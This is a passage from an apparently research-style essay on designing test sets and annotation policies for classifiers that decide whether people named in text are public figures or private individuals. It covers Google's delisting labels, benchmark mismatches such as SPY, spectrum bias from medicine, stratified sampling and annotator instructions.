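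Labelling a person in relation to a topic follows American law and works well for the nurse, who is public on her professional conduct and private on her marriage. But the topic can be hard to define. The judges in the Dr. Luke case could not agree on how to describe the controversy. A tester can avoid that disagreement by stating the topic in each test case, although the wording will then decide some of the labels.

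The smallest unit labelled is a single statement. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) labels sensitive statements in chatbot prompts. It defines a sensitive statement as a piece of text, such as a clause, that reveals specific personal attributes. A reasoning model marked these statements in a dataset of 9,757 prompts, and the researchers checked 200 by hand and found an error rate of 2.5%. *PPU-Bench* (2026) also labels units smaller than a person, dividing facts about 500 public figures into basic, sensitive and ordinary information.

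The labels in *PPU-Bench* measure how sensitive a fact is. They can't measure whether a person is public or private, because everyone in the benchmark is a public figure. A senator's diagnosis and a plumber's diagnosis are equally sensitive, so a classifier could label both correctly without distinguishing the public figure from the private individual. Statement labels help decide what to mask, but they can't replace a label for the person.

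The best unit to label when testing a public-figure classifier is probably a person named in a particular text, with a stated topic and date. This requires more labelling, because 200 people, three topics and two dates make 1,200 cases instead of 200, and five annotators would make 6,000 judgements instead of 1,000. But a president is public on most topics in most years, so the tester can label clear cases like that once and use the extra cases only for borderline people. If 40 of the 200 people are borderline, the total falls to 400 cases and 2,000 judgements.

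### Which answers annotators can give

The labels "public" and "private" match the software's eventual choice between leaving a name and masking it. They don't record the reason for the decision, so annotators can agree on a label while applying different rules. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of models that read images, includes a two-way rule of this kind in the instructions for a model that removes photographs of identifiable private individuals from a dataset. The model may keep a photograph of a well-known public figure "whom you can reasonably recognize or name". Under that rule, a councillor is private if the model has never seen her face, whatever office she holds. Someone who later used the label "private" could not tell that the model had failed to recognize her.

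An ordered scale keeps more detail than two classes. An annotator might rate someone from one (unknown outside their own circle) to five (known to almost everyone). *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale like this for texts, running from "harmless" to "extremely private", and reports the share of texts that a language model rated three or higher. Such a cut-off turns the scale back into two classes, so a three is treated the same as a five but differently from a two.

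A scale for people also has to put everyone in a single order, which doesn't work for the councillor and the producer. More people have heard of the producer's work, but the councillor spends public money and answers to voters. An annotator who ranks by fame would put the producer higher, one who ranks by office would put the councillor higher, and averaging their scores would hide that they used different criteria.

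A third option is to label people by role, such as national politician, local official, entertainer, senior business figure, person briefly in the news, or none of these. Roles are harder to score, because someone must decide which roles count as public before marking a classifier that answers only "public" or "private". They also split the test set into small groups, and some people belong to several. Still, a tester can reuse them under a new policy. Facebook's leaked guidelines from 2020 treated local politicians as public figures, while Meta's published rules from 2024 do not. If a test set labels councillors "local official", a tester can score it under either rule by changing one entry in a lookup table. If it labels them only "public", someone has to go through all the public people again to find the councillors.

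Future versions of Privacy Filter may distinguish people more clearly. PII Eraser's *A Look at OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, a blog post by a company with a competing product, points out two unreleased label sets in OpenAI's published code. One contains both `private_person` and `other_person`, which would make it possible to tell missed names from names left unmasked on purpose. But the code that PII Eraser quotes does not define "other", which could cover a president, a company's lawyer or a character in a novel.

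Whichever labels a tester chooses, some texts won't contain enough information to apply them. For example, a sentence that says only that Ben Morgan called on Tuesday gives no basis for deciding whether Morgan is a public figure. Annotators who must choose will guess, and nobody will be able to tell those guesses from the other labels. A separate "not enough information" answer prevents this, but annotators can also use it to avoid difficult cases, so the instructions should reserve it for missing facts. The teacher's case doesn't qualify, because it can be hard even for someone who knows all the facts, and annotators who disagree about it are disagreeing about the rule.

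Datasets that let annotators answer "unclear" often drop those answers before scoring, as happened to the undecidable photographs in PicAlert. OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on CredData, a collection of computer code in which annotators had marked possible passwords as real, not real or unknown, and kept only the "real" labels. If the rest of the text stayed in the test, as the model card seems to imply, the test treated strings marked "unknown" as harmless. Doing the same with people would mean scoring every unclear name as public.

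### Google's delisting decisions

The largest known exercise in labelling people this way is Google's handling of delisting requests. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3.2 million web addresses that about 503,000 requesters asked Google to delist between May 2014 and May 2019. At least one human reviewer decided every request. Reviewers checked that the request was valid, then considered who the requester was, what the page contained and what kind of site had published it.

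In January 2016 the reviewers also began labelling each requester with one of six categories. The table covers the roughly 1.9 million addresses requested from then on.

| Category | Who belongs in it | Share of addresses | Delisting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private individual | Anyone who fits no other category | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minor | Anyone under 18 | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Non-governmental public figure | Someone known internationally, or with a significant role in public life in a region or area | 4.0% | 37.7% |
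| Government official or politician | Anyone who holds or has held such a position | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Corporate entity | Someone filing for a business | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Deceased person | Someone filing for a person who has died | 0.4% | 24.3% |

"Private individual" is the default category, and reviewers needed a reason to choose any other. It therefore mixes people they judged to be private with people whose public role they never noticed. The default also let reviewers label every requester without an option for missing information. It may well be the right choice for protecting people, since wrongly labelling someone private exposes nobody. But it is risky for a test set, because an annotator who does no research gives the same label as one who searches carefully and finds nothing.

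The definition of a non-governmental public figure includes people who are not widely famous. Google's example of a regional or specialist figure is an academic well known in their field, so the invented producer would probably qualify. The teacher would stay in the default category. The councillor would count as an official for life, because the category includes former officials and sets no time limit.

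The six categories also mix different kinds of facts. "Minor" is about age, "deceased" about whether the person is alive, and "official" about work. A 16-year-old film star fits two categories, but the study allows only one per requester. A tester could avoid this conflict by recording age and role separately.

A person's status alone does not decide what Google delists. The delisting rates for private individuals and non-governmental public figures are only about nine percentage points apart, and more than half of the web addresses from private individuals stayed in the results. Some of those requests failed because of mistakes such as an incomplete address. Such mistakes account for about a quarter of the total, but even if private individuals had made all of them, about a third of their valid addresses would still have stayed.

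The page's content made a much bigger difference. With the faulty requests left out, reviewers delisted 96.8% of pages with personal information such as home addresses and contact details, 48.2% of those about crimes, 20.7% of those with ordinary professional information and 3.4% of those about the requester's politics. Bertram and colleagues don't break these figures down by category of requester, so the low rate for officials may partly reflect the kinds of pages they ask to delist. An official who asked to delist a home address might have succeeded as often as anyone else.

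Google has treated similar material differently depending on what the person did for a living when they asked for its removal. It delisted nude images from an adult webcam site for someone who had since moved to a career outside the industry. It refused to delist most of the pages in requests about another adult site, because the requesters still worked as performers and the content was relevant to their careers.

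These figures count addresses rather than people. The busiest 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16.3% of all the addresses in the study. The data also cover only people who chose to complain, so 84.3% is not the share of private individuals among people named online. The reviewers assigned the categories while deciding the requests, so someone inclined to refuse a request may have been more likely to call the requester a public figure. That would make status seem to affect decisions more than it did.

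Merging categories can also produce a rate that matches none of them. Google's *Updating our "right to be forgotten" Transparency Report* describes the breakdown as private individuals against "non-private individuals", and gives officials and corporate entities as examples of the second group. Combining public figures, officials and corporate entities from the table gives a delisting rate of about 20%, although their separate rates are 37.7%, 13.2% and zero.

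Nobody outside Google can check the labels. Bertram and colleagues, who all worked there, say they can't publish even a sample linking web addresses to labels, because it could identify people who had asked for privacy. They don't report how often two reviewers agreed, and outsiders can't measure this by labelling a sample themselves. The paper cites an earlier outside study that had only 283 delisted addresses, all of which news organisations had made public. Anyone who publishes a test set of real borderline people faces the same problem, because its names and texts would expose the people it labels as private.

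### When the dataset and the classifier follow different rules

A classifier can lose points for correctly following its own label policy if the test set follows a different one. Privacy Filter's results on the SPY dataset are an example.

In *SPY*, Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov (2025) wanted to separate private details from names that are harmless to publish, such as that of Microsoft's chief executive. They had a language model write 4,197 legal questions and 4,491 medical consultations. The model then added invented personal details, first for each text's author and then for other people. Only the author's details count as personal information.

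This rule is easy to apply because the researchers control whose details go in at each stage. But it separates authors from everyone else rather than private individuals from public figures. In one text, Nuria Batista, a marketing coordinator, asks for legal advice and mentions the office of an attorney, Emily Brown. SPY labels Batista's name and leaves Brown's unlabelled, which is reasonable for a lawyer at her place of work. The same rule would also leave the name of an author's sister or sick child unlabelled. Savkin and colleagues acknowledge that information about people close to the author can also be personal and that their dataset does not cover it.

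OpenAI ran Privacy Filter on SPY as released and then after further training on parts of the dataset:

| Share of SPY's training data used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| 50% | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.983 |

The untrained filter found about 80% of what was labelled in SPY. Its F1 was low, at 0.545, mainly because most of what it masked had no label in SPY. OpenAI says that precision fell because SPY excludes other people from its labels, and that recall fell because the dataset's account numbers are unusual.

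The size of the jump supports this explanation. Training on one percent of the data, fewer than 90 texts, more than doubled precision. The filter could already find names, so it probably learned quickly whose details to mask. The 0.962 score is therefore a poor guide to its judgement about public figures. A filter that has learned to protect only the author will leave the author's sister's details unmasked, and SPY will count that false-public error as correct.

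Other software shows the same pattern. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that treats every name as personal information, found 79% of the labelled names in SPY's legal questions, but only 18% of the names it flagged had a label. A small model that Savkin and colleagues had trained on SPY's medical texts found 93% of the labelled names in the same questions, and 87% of the names it flagged had a label.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter on 32 benchmarks and measured a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.82 on SPY's medical texts. The low precision is at least partly due to a rule the filter was never trained to follow. Uppala attributes it to a general tendency of the model to mask too much, which may be part of the explanation, since precision was also below 0.5 on some other datasets.

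Converting one set of label names to another does not remove the problem. OpenAI converted SPY's `NAME` and `USERNAME` labels to `private_person`, and *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) applies a similar conversion to every model it compares on SPY. The label names then match, but the conversion doesn't preserve SPY's rule that `NAME` covers only the name of the text's author.

MultiCoNER, a dataset for finding names of all kinds, creates the opposite problem. Uppala counted every person in it as a `private_person` and measured a recall of only 0.28 in English. Uppala attributes this to unfamiliar text and rules out a mismatch between labels. But according to *SemEval-2023 Task 2* (2023), the sentences come from Wikipedia, and the names in them are ones that Wikipedia links to. The categories of people in *MultiCoNER v2* (2023) include politicians, athletes, artists and scientists. Many of these people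 must be public figures, so the filter may have been right not to flag their names, and Uppala's scoring would count each of those names as a miss.

Such cases can't be counted because the filter has a single background label, but they can't explain all of the filter's errors. Its F1 was 0.40 in English but 0.05 in Italian and 0.03 in Ukrainian, although the names come from Wikipedia in all three languages. The dataset also removes capital letters and punctuation, which makes names harder to spot.

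Privacy Filter's headline F1 of 96% comes from PII-Masking-300k, where this conflict can't arise because OpenAI counted every labelled name as private. A filter that often misclassified private individuals as public figures would have missed many names and lost recall, so the high score is weak evidence against that kind of error. The evidence is weaker still because the 96% covers every type of personal information. Uppala scored names separately on the same dataset, requiring exact boundaries, and found an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.97 for email addresses.

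This dataset can reveal almost no false-private errors, because one could appear only if the filter masked a public figure's name that the dataset had left unlabelled. When OpenAI reviewed unlabelled text that the filter had masked, it classed about 10,000 items as missing labels and excluded them from its corrected score. Most were probably ordinary omissions, but OpenAI checked whether each item was personal information, not whether the person was a public figure.

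Newer synthetic datasets can have the same gap. Every identifier in *REDACT* (2026) is invented, so only the surrounding text can make someone a public figure. That would be enough for a test if the texts were written for the purpose. For example, invented council minutes could name a councillor and a resident who complained about a blocked drain, with instructions to keep the councillor's name and mask the resident's. A filter that masked both names, or neither, would get one wrong.

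## Choosing people for the test set, including the hard cases

The quickest way to fill a test set is to list famous people, because rankings of film stars are easy to download and nobody publishes a directory of former reality-show contestants or parish clerks. Famous people are also easy to label. Five annotators will quickly agree that a president is "public", and high agreement makes a dataset look well made. If the tester then discards the people the annotators disagreed about, agreement rises further, but the test loses the cases most likely to separate a good classifier from a mediocre one.

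Rankings by attention also cover a narrow range of people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of language models used as annotators, started with the 1,000 Wikipedia articles about people that had the most views between October 2025 and October 2026. It dropped five that did not describe an individual, such as one on a dynasty. Of the remaining 995 people, 382 worked in film and television, 229 in sport, 147 in music, 123 in politics and 114 in all other fields. The list suited a study of what models already know about people, but it would give a test set for a public-figure classifier almost no private individuals and probably no town councillors.

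A classifier can also label famous people correctly just by recognising their names. If a text gives a well-known actor's name and says only that she had lunch in Leeds, nothing in it shows that she is a public figure, but a model that has seen her name thousands of times will still get the label right. Its score on such texts is therefore weak evidence of how it would label someone whose name it has never seen.

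### Proxy labels

Researchers who need thousands of labels rarely judge each person individually. Instead, they use a proxy label, a fact that is easy to look up and usually goes along with being a public figure.

The 2020 tweet dataset in *Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information* used Twitter's verification badge to separate public figures from private individuals. The tweets date from February 2018, when Twitter gave the badge to accounts it had checked and considered of public interest. Under this rule, a mayor without a verified account would have counted as private, as would any public figure who didn't use Twitter. A junior reporter whose newspaper had arranged verification for its staff could have counted as public. The masking tool released with the dataset also relied on the badge. It removed phone numbers and email addresses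 from a tweet only if the account was unverified, so a verified person's home number would have stayed in the text.

In November 2022, Twitter began selling the blue badge to subscribers. In April 2023, it started removing the badge from accounts that had received it under the old rules and did not pay. The badge now mostly shows that somebody has a subscription. The same code run today could label a plumber with a subscription as public and a novelist without one as private, so anyone who reuses such labels needs to know the date of the lookup.

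An encyclopedia entry is a more stable proxy. *POLygraph* (2024) builds its index of public figures from DBpedia entries in Polish or English. Treating everyone else as private is reasonable for a tool that cleans a news archive before release, because it protects people. As a source of test labels, however, this rule would label most village mayors as private, along with foreign politicians who have entries only in other languages. It would also label many athletes who competed once, decades ago, as public figures, because they have Wikipedia articles.

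Nobody seems to have measured how many public figures such databases omit. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) offers a hint. It describes a database built by asking a language model for facts. The researchers sampled 1,000 of its entries and found that 36.8% had no counterpart in Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia. The sample covers things of every kind, and the model may have made some of them up, so the figure doesn't measure the share of people missing from Wikidata. Still, a missing entry is weak evidence that someone is private.

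Celebrity corpora combine two proxies for being a public figure, a verified account and an encyclopedia entry. *Celebrity Profiling* (Wiegmann, Stein and Potthast, 2019) counted someone as a celebrity if they had a verified Twitter account, a Wikipedia article and a Wikidata item. Of all 297,878 verified accounts, the researchers matched 71,706 to a person. Requiring both proxies means fewer people are wrongly labelled public, but more are left out. In a check against 28,454 known pairs of accounts and people, the method linked only 124 wrongly but missed 7,751. The researchers acknowledge a bias towards Western and especially English-speaking celebrities, and 77% of the accounts tweeted only in English. Of the people whose sex Wikidata records, 72% are men.

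The corpus used in PAN's *Celebrity Profiling 2019* competition has no private individuals. Entrants had to sort people by fame into "rising", "star" and "superstar". A tester reusing the data would have to find private individuals elsewhere, which creates a problem familiar to medical researchers.

The newest shortcut is to ask a model for names, but this yields only people the model already knows. *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025) used a list of names from GPT-4o-mini, from which two annotators deleted repeated, ambiguous and invented names, leaving 863. Deleting ambiguous names also tends to remove people who share a name with somebody else, and a classifier will have to handle many such people.

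Telling a model to think of obscure people doesn't help much. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, had GPT-5 write factual questions at set levels of obscurity, then used other models to sort them into seven levels of difficulty. About 82% were in the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty the prompt requested. For the harder levels, Li sampled from databases instead of using generated questions.

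All these shortcuts can help a tester find candidates, but they become harmful when they also supply the labels, because the test then measures whether the classifier can predict who has a badge or an article. If the labels came from Wikipedia, a model trained on it would have a large advantage.

### The spectrum effect

In 1978 two American doctors, Ransohoff and Feinstein, warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can look better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of both sick and healthy people. Their two examples, the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for bowel cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, had both raised early hopes and then disappointed. Later writers called the problem spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect.

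Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain how this effect arises. Many conditions come in degrees, and every measurement has some error. A small error can change the diagnosis of someone close to the threshold but not of someone far from it. A test therefore makes fewer mistakes when fewer people in the study are near the threshold. In one of their simulations, a test detected 85% of the sick when many people were close to the threshold. In another, with the same share of sick people but fewer near the threshold, it detected 98%.

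In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the effect on real blood samples. They used 856 samples from residents of one German county to compare several COVID-19 antibody tests with a slower laboratory method, which measures whether blood can neutralise the virus. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate results on the slower method and scored the tests again. Sensitivity, the medical name for recall, rose by nearly 10 percentage points for one test, 9 for another, 7 for a third (to 100%) and 2 for a fourth. These inflated scores closely resembled the ones the tests' manufacturers had published.

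Collecting the two classes from different places has a similar effect. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) examined 184 studies of 218 diagnostic tests. Some studies compared patients known to be sick with a separate healthy group, while others tested the kind of patients a doctor would normally see. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people, was three times as high with the first design (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the ratio would make a test that is 80% accurate in both groups look about 87% accurate in both. A tester who takes public figures from a celebrity corpus and private individuals from a phone book is using the first design.

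Suppose a public-figure classifier is right about 98% of people who are easy to classify and 60% of borderline people. If a tenth of the test set is borderline, it scores 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 60 = 94.2%. If four tenths are borderline, the same classifier scores 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 60 = 82.8%. Both scores are correct, but readers need to know the mix to interpret them.

The mix of easy and borderline people can also determine which of two classifiers scores higher. Suppose a competitor is right about 96% of easy people and 75% of borderline ones. It scores 93.9% on the first test set, against 94.2% for the original classifier, and 87.6% on the second, against 82.8%. The two score the same when about 12% of the people are borderline. On a test set with only celebrities and complete unknowns, the original classifier would score two points higher, and a buyer who relied on that result would choose the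 classifier that makes more mistakes about borderline people such as councillors.

The medical comparison is imperfect because the right label for a borderline person, unlike the presence of cancer, often depends on how "public figure" is defined. For some of the 40% that the first classifier got "wrong", its label may have been reasonable.

### How quickly models' knowledge runs out

A classifier might be able to handle borderline people if it had information about who they were, but evidence from 2026 suggests that models often lack this information, at least without a search engine.

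Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists. A model received full credit for naming the researcher's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author, and half credit for the field alone. The table shows the average score, which Li calls recognition, and the share of researchers whom more than half the models recognised.

| Citations of the researcher's work | Average recognition | Recognised by most models |
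|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 7% | 0% |
| 100–499 | 16% | 10% |
| 500–999 | 24% | 19% |
| 1,000–4,999 | 38% | 37% |
| 5,000–9,999 | 52% | 61% |
| 10,000 or more | 59% | 69% |

The averages include many small models, so they understate how many people the best models can recognise. But even those answered only 22–28% of the hardest questions, half of which were about researchers. Google's reviewers would probably count many academics with thousands of citations as public figures, but a model that relied on memory would often fail to recognise them.

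Citations explained only part of the difference. Researchers who had a Wikipedia page or were associated with very popular software had recognition rates of at least 86%, regardless of citation count. With citations held constant, researchers with common East Asian names had a recognition rate of 22.6%, compared with 44.6% for those with distinctive names. A test set of people with distinctive English names would hide this weakness.

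The pattern extends beyond academics. When Li asked for the names of institutions, landmarks and places, average recognition was 30% for those with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, 61% for six to 15, and 73% for 16 or more. Even the least known had a Wikipedia article, which a typical town councillor lacks.

Newer models won't necessarily fix this for small classifiers. Li found that models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) stored more facts, but among open models of a given size, later releases stored no more than earlier ones. A small filter that runs on an office computer will therefore have to rely mainly on the text. An assistant that can search the web can look people up, so the same test set may be hard for the filter but fairly easy for the assistant.

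### Drawing the sample

The surest way to avoid a test set full of celebrities is to collect texts first and take the names from them. A tester evaluating a filter for town records should collect town records, and one evaluating a chatbot should collect, with users' permission, the kinds of requests they send. The names in those texts will include complainants, contractors and deputy clerks who wouldn't be on any list of notable people.

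The next step is to divide the names into strata, groups that the tester samples and scores separately. Five features matter most:

- **Role.** Politicians, officials, entertainers, business figures and people with no public role raise different questions under most definitions.
- **Reach.** A person may be known nationally, in one town or only within a trade.
- **Country.** Definitions differ between countries, and so does the amount of text about people who live there.
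- **Language.** A model may know someone from articles in one language and miss the name in another.
- **Recency.** Somebody who was in the news last week is a different case from somebody who was in it eleven years ago.

Combining six roles, three levels of reach, five countries, four languages and three periods would make 1,080 strata, most of them empty. It is more practical to stratify by role and reach, then check that each country, language and period has enough people overall.

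A news archive may mention one president 1,000 times, but those mentions are not independent tests. A tester should normally include each person only once, or at least limit how often anyone can appear, and decide whether to calculate the final score per person or per mention.

If the tester samples in proportion to the texts, borderline strata will be tiny. The remedy is to oversample them, then give each stratum its real share when calculating the overall score. Here is an invented example with 100 people in each stratum:

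| Stratum | Share in a news archive | Share in town records | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally known people | 30% | 5% | 99% |
| People with no public role | 55% | 60% | 97% |
| Local officials | 8% | 30% | 70% |
| People known only within a trade | 4% | 3% | 60% |
| People briefly in the news | 3% | 2% | 50% |

The plain average accuracy over the 500 people is about 75%, but that isn't the accuracy to expect on any real collection of texts. Weighting each stratum's accuracy by its share of a collection gives about 93% for the news archive and 87% for the town records, so the same labels can serve both customers. The shares should come from a random sample of each collection, not from figures like Google's, which cover only people who complained.

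Scores for individual strata are less precise than they look. If a classifier scores 70% on a stratum of 100 local officials, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 9 percentage points. Its true accuracy on local officials could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 79%, so if another classifier scored 74% on a different sample of 100, that would not be enough to conclude that it was better. Halving the margin requires four times as many people.

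Without oversampling, the margins would be much wider. A proportional sample of 500 from the news archive would contain only 15 people briefly in the news, and if the classifier were right about half of them, the margin would be 25 points. Oversampling has little effect on the margin for the archive's overall score, which in this example is about two points under either design, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large stratum of people with no public role.

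### Picking cases because people or models disagree

Role and reach are only rough guides to who is borderline. A more direct method is to have two annotators or several models label a large pool, then select the people they disagree on. One objection is that the resulting set contains too few clear cases to be representative, so a low score on it might not show how the classifier performs in normal use.

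If a test set over-represents hard cases, reweighting can correct the raw score as long as the tester knows each person's chance of selection and nobody's chance was zero. Einhauser and colleagues used this method in a study of blood samples from 4,185 participants, which were too many to test with a slow laboratory method. They ran three quick antibody tests on everyone, and 432 people tested positive on at least one. They then used the slow method on samples from 430 of these people and from 426 of the 3,753 who had tested negative on all three. They weighted each sample in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a negative counted for roughly nine people and a positive for about one. The weighted results therefore described the whole group.

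A tester can use annotator disagreement to select people, taking everyone whose label was disputed and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, no weighting can recover the classifier's accuracy on people the annotators agreed about. The sample also helps the tester find cases where the annotators all agreed on the wrong label.

If models do the first pass, they may often all miss the same public figures. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. Each model didn't know 67–93% of the facts in each language. For any two model families, 75–91% of the facts that at least one didn't know were unknown to both. If five models all label a provincial judge private, they may never have come across her. Checking only the people models disagree about will therefore miss public figures whom none of them know.

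It is also unfair to select cases with a model and then score that model on them. Li used six models to sort questions by difficulty, assigning a question to a level if that level's model answered it and the next weaker one did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro defined the second-hardest level and scored about 90% on it, a score Li dismisses as a product of the method. Picking the people a model got wrong would instead make its score too low. The simplest solution is to select cases with models that won't be in the comparison.

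Human disagreement has a different weakness, because some of it comes from carelessness. One annotator may have misread a sentence or clicked the wrong button, and disputed cases will contain a disproportionate number of these mistakes. New annotators who haven't seen the first labels should therefore relabel the selected people. Ransohoff and Feinstein gave similar advice about medicine, where a doctor who already knows a test result may be influenced by it when making the diagnosis.

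The opposite policy, deleting disputed cases, is more common and usually does more harm here. Li dropped about 15% of the questions because a weaker model had answered correctly where a stronger one had failed, which suggested that the answer was ambiguous. That filter makes sense for a question about when a museum was founded. But when the question is whether someone is a public figure, ambiguity is often the reason to include the case, so the same filter could remove many of the people the test is meant to cover.

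### Real people and invented ones

A sample drawn from real texts will contain real private individuals, who would probably prefer not to be listed in a test set, even with the label "private". Borderline people are the most exposed. A file containing the name of the teacher from the viral video, her story and a note that annotators disagreed about her would revive the episode for everyone who downloads it. In Europe such a file is personal data, so the tester also needs a legal basis for keeping it.

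Two papers offer partial solutions. *Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information* released identifiable tweets, but only to people who signed a data use agreement. It considered the risk minimal because the tweets were picked at random and not for any sensitive subject. A tester who deliberately looks for borderline people can't make that argument. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) used public records but kept only first names and reported on groups of names. That worked because it was studying the names themselves. A public-figure test can't reduce people to first names, because each label belongs to a particular person.

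The tester can keep the real cases private and publish the label policy, the sampling method and the score for each stratum. Outsiders then can't check the labels, which is also the weakness of Google's delisting data. Li points out that scores rise if test questions leak into training data. Hiding the questions reduces that risk but prevents other researchers from repeating the measurement. Asking for consent, as the dossier study did, is better for the people involved, but those who agree are unlikely to resemble those who refuse.

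Invented people avoid most of these problems and make cleaner experiments possible. A tester can write two versions of the same minutes that differ only in whether Maria Lund chairs the planning committee or lives next to the building site, rather than naming a councillor and a resident in one version. Only her role can then explain a difference in the classifier's answers. A tester can also replace a president's name with an invented one in a report of a speech, leaving the rest unchanged, to see how much the classifier relied on recognising the name.

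Made-up names can also reveal guessing. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait, and counted every fact in the answers as an error. A tester could likewise give a classifier invented names in sentences that contain no information about whether the person is a public figure. The classifier would have no basis for answering "public", so any such answer must come from something irrelevant, such as how the name sounds.

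Invented people can't test whether a classifier recognises a real regional politician or confuses a private individual with a famous namesake. Real texts also mention a person's job three pages before the relevant passage, misspell the name or assume that local readers know who the mayor is. Invented examples usually do none of this unless the writer adds it deliberately. They could still harm a real person, since a plausible name probably belongs to somebody, so the tester should search for each name before attaching an embarrassing story to it.

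Both the public and private classes need a mix of real and invented people, with the real private individuals in a part of the test set that the tester doesn't publish. Officials and celebrities have less to lose from being listed, which is a reason to use real people for the public class and invented people for the private one. But a classifier could then get a perfect score by answering "public" whenever it recognised a name, and the test would not show that it misclassifies real councillors whose names it doesn't recognise.

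## Choosing and instructing the annotators

Lawyers, content moderators, ordinary readers and victims of online exposure would probably disagree about how to label the viral teacher. Before hiring anyone, a tester has to decide whose labels the classifier should match. Averaging votes from different groups can produce a label that none of the groups would defend, so a test set that uses several groups should record which group each vote came from.

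### What each group contributes

A lawyer labelling a music producer would apply legal doctrine, asking which controversy the text concerns and whether he tried to influence it, and would care less about how many people know his name. Lawyers should set the label when the policy borrows a legal test, as it might in software that warns editors about defamation. Legal training doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since twelve judges split eight to four over whether Dr. Luke was a public figure.

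Moderators apply a rulebook, often in a hurry. Their labels suit a test of software that will take over part of their work on the same platform. In *The Gray Area* (2026), Alipour, Phadke and colleagues studied 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one decision in seven belonged to a case in which moderators had contradicted each other. Bots took part in nearly half of those, so disputes between humans alone account for about 7% of decisions. Doxxing (posting someone's private details) was more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones. *Venire* (2024) cites two smaller studies of moderators that found disagreement rates of 23% and 13%. Rates should be higher for a test set with many borderline people than for a moderator's normal workload.

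Reddit moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had, on average, been moderators for 51 days longer than the person they reversed. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. But junior moderators may also hesitate to overrule senior ones, so the last decision in a moderation log isn't necessarily the correct label.

Ordinary readers should set the label when the tester wants to know whether a classifier's behaviour would surprise the public, because they report social expectations. Those expectations may differ, however. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people about profiling and found them polarised over whether investigating public information violates privacy at all. Averaging such answers could produce a moderate position that few respondents held.

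People whose private information has been exposed know which details cause harm, and that knowledge can affect how they label. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced datasets, describes a project that compared annotators who had ties to a Chicago community with social work graduate students. Although the students had trained for the task, their labels differed significantly from the community annotators'. The difference doesn't show which group was right.

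The same experience can make people more willing to accept false-private errors. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes work with South Asian activists and researchers who had encountered or responded to online abuse, to build a browser tool that hides abusive posts from its user. Interviewees thought it acceptable for the tool to hide too much of some kinds of speech, such as hate speech. That preference is reasonable for somebody's own screen, but a filter for town records that followed it might harm voters by blacking out the councillor's name.

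Victims of exposure should therefore set the labels for tools meant to protect them. For other tools, they can help write the label policy and rate how much harm each false-public error would do. The work may distress them. Annotators for *ALTO* (2026), a collection of texts about online abuse of women in Africa and the Levant, received training in coping with harmful material before they began labelling.

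### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

Annotation instructions can be descriptive or prescriptive. Under descriptive instructions, annotators give their own opinions, as they would in a survey, while under prescriptive instructions they apply a written policy whether or not they like it. For the reality-show nurse, a descriptive question would be "Do you think she should count as a public figure?", and a prescriptive one would be "Does she meet the policy's criteria on this topic and date?"

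*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced these terms and reported a test of the difference on hate speech. The researchers recruited 60 people in the UK through a crowdsourcing site and randomly assigned them to three groups, each with ten men and ten women. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. To make disagreement likely, the researchers chose posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

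| Group | Question | Extra material | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a measure of chance-corrected agreement, on which 0 is what luck would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

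The control group's result matters most for a public-figure test. Its members were given a two-part definition, that a post must be abusive and must target a protected group, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who simply gave their opinion. A label policy that defines a public figure only as "someone with a role in public life" would probably not improve agreement either. Annotators need rules, with worked examples, for the cases that will come up, such as former contestants and part-time councillors.

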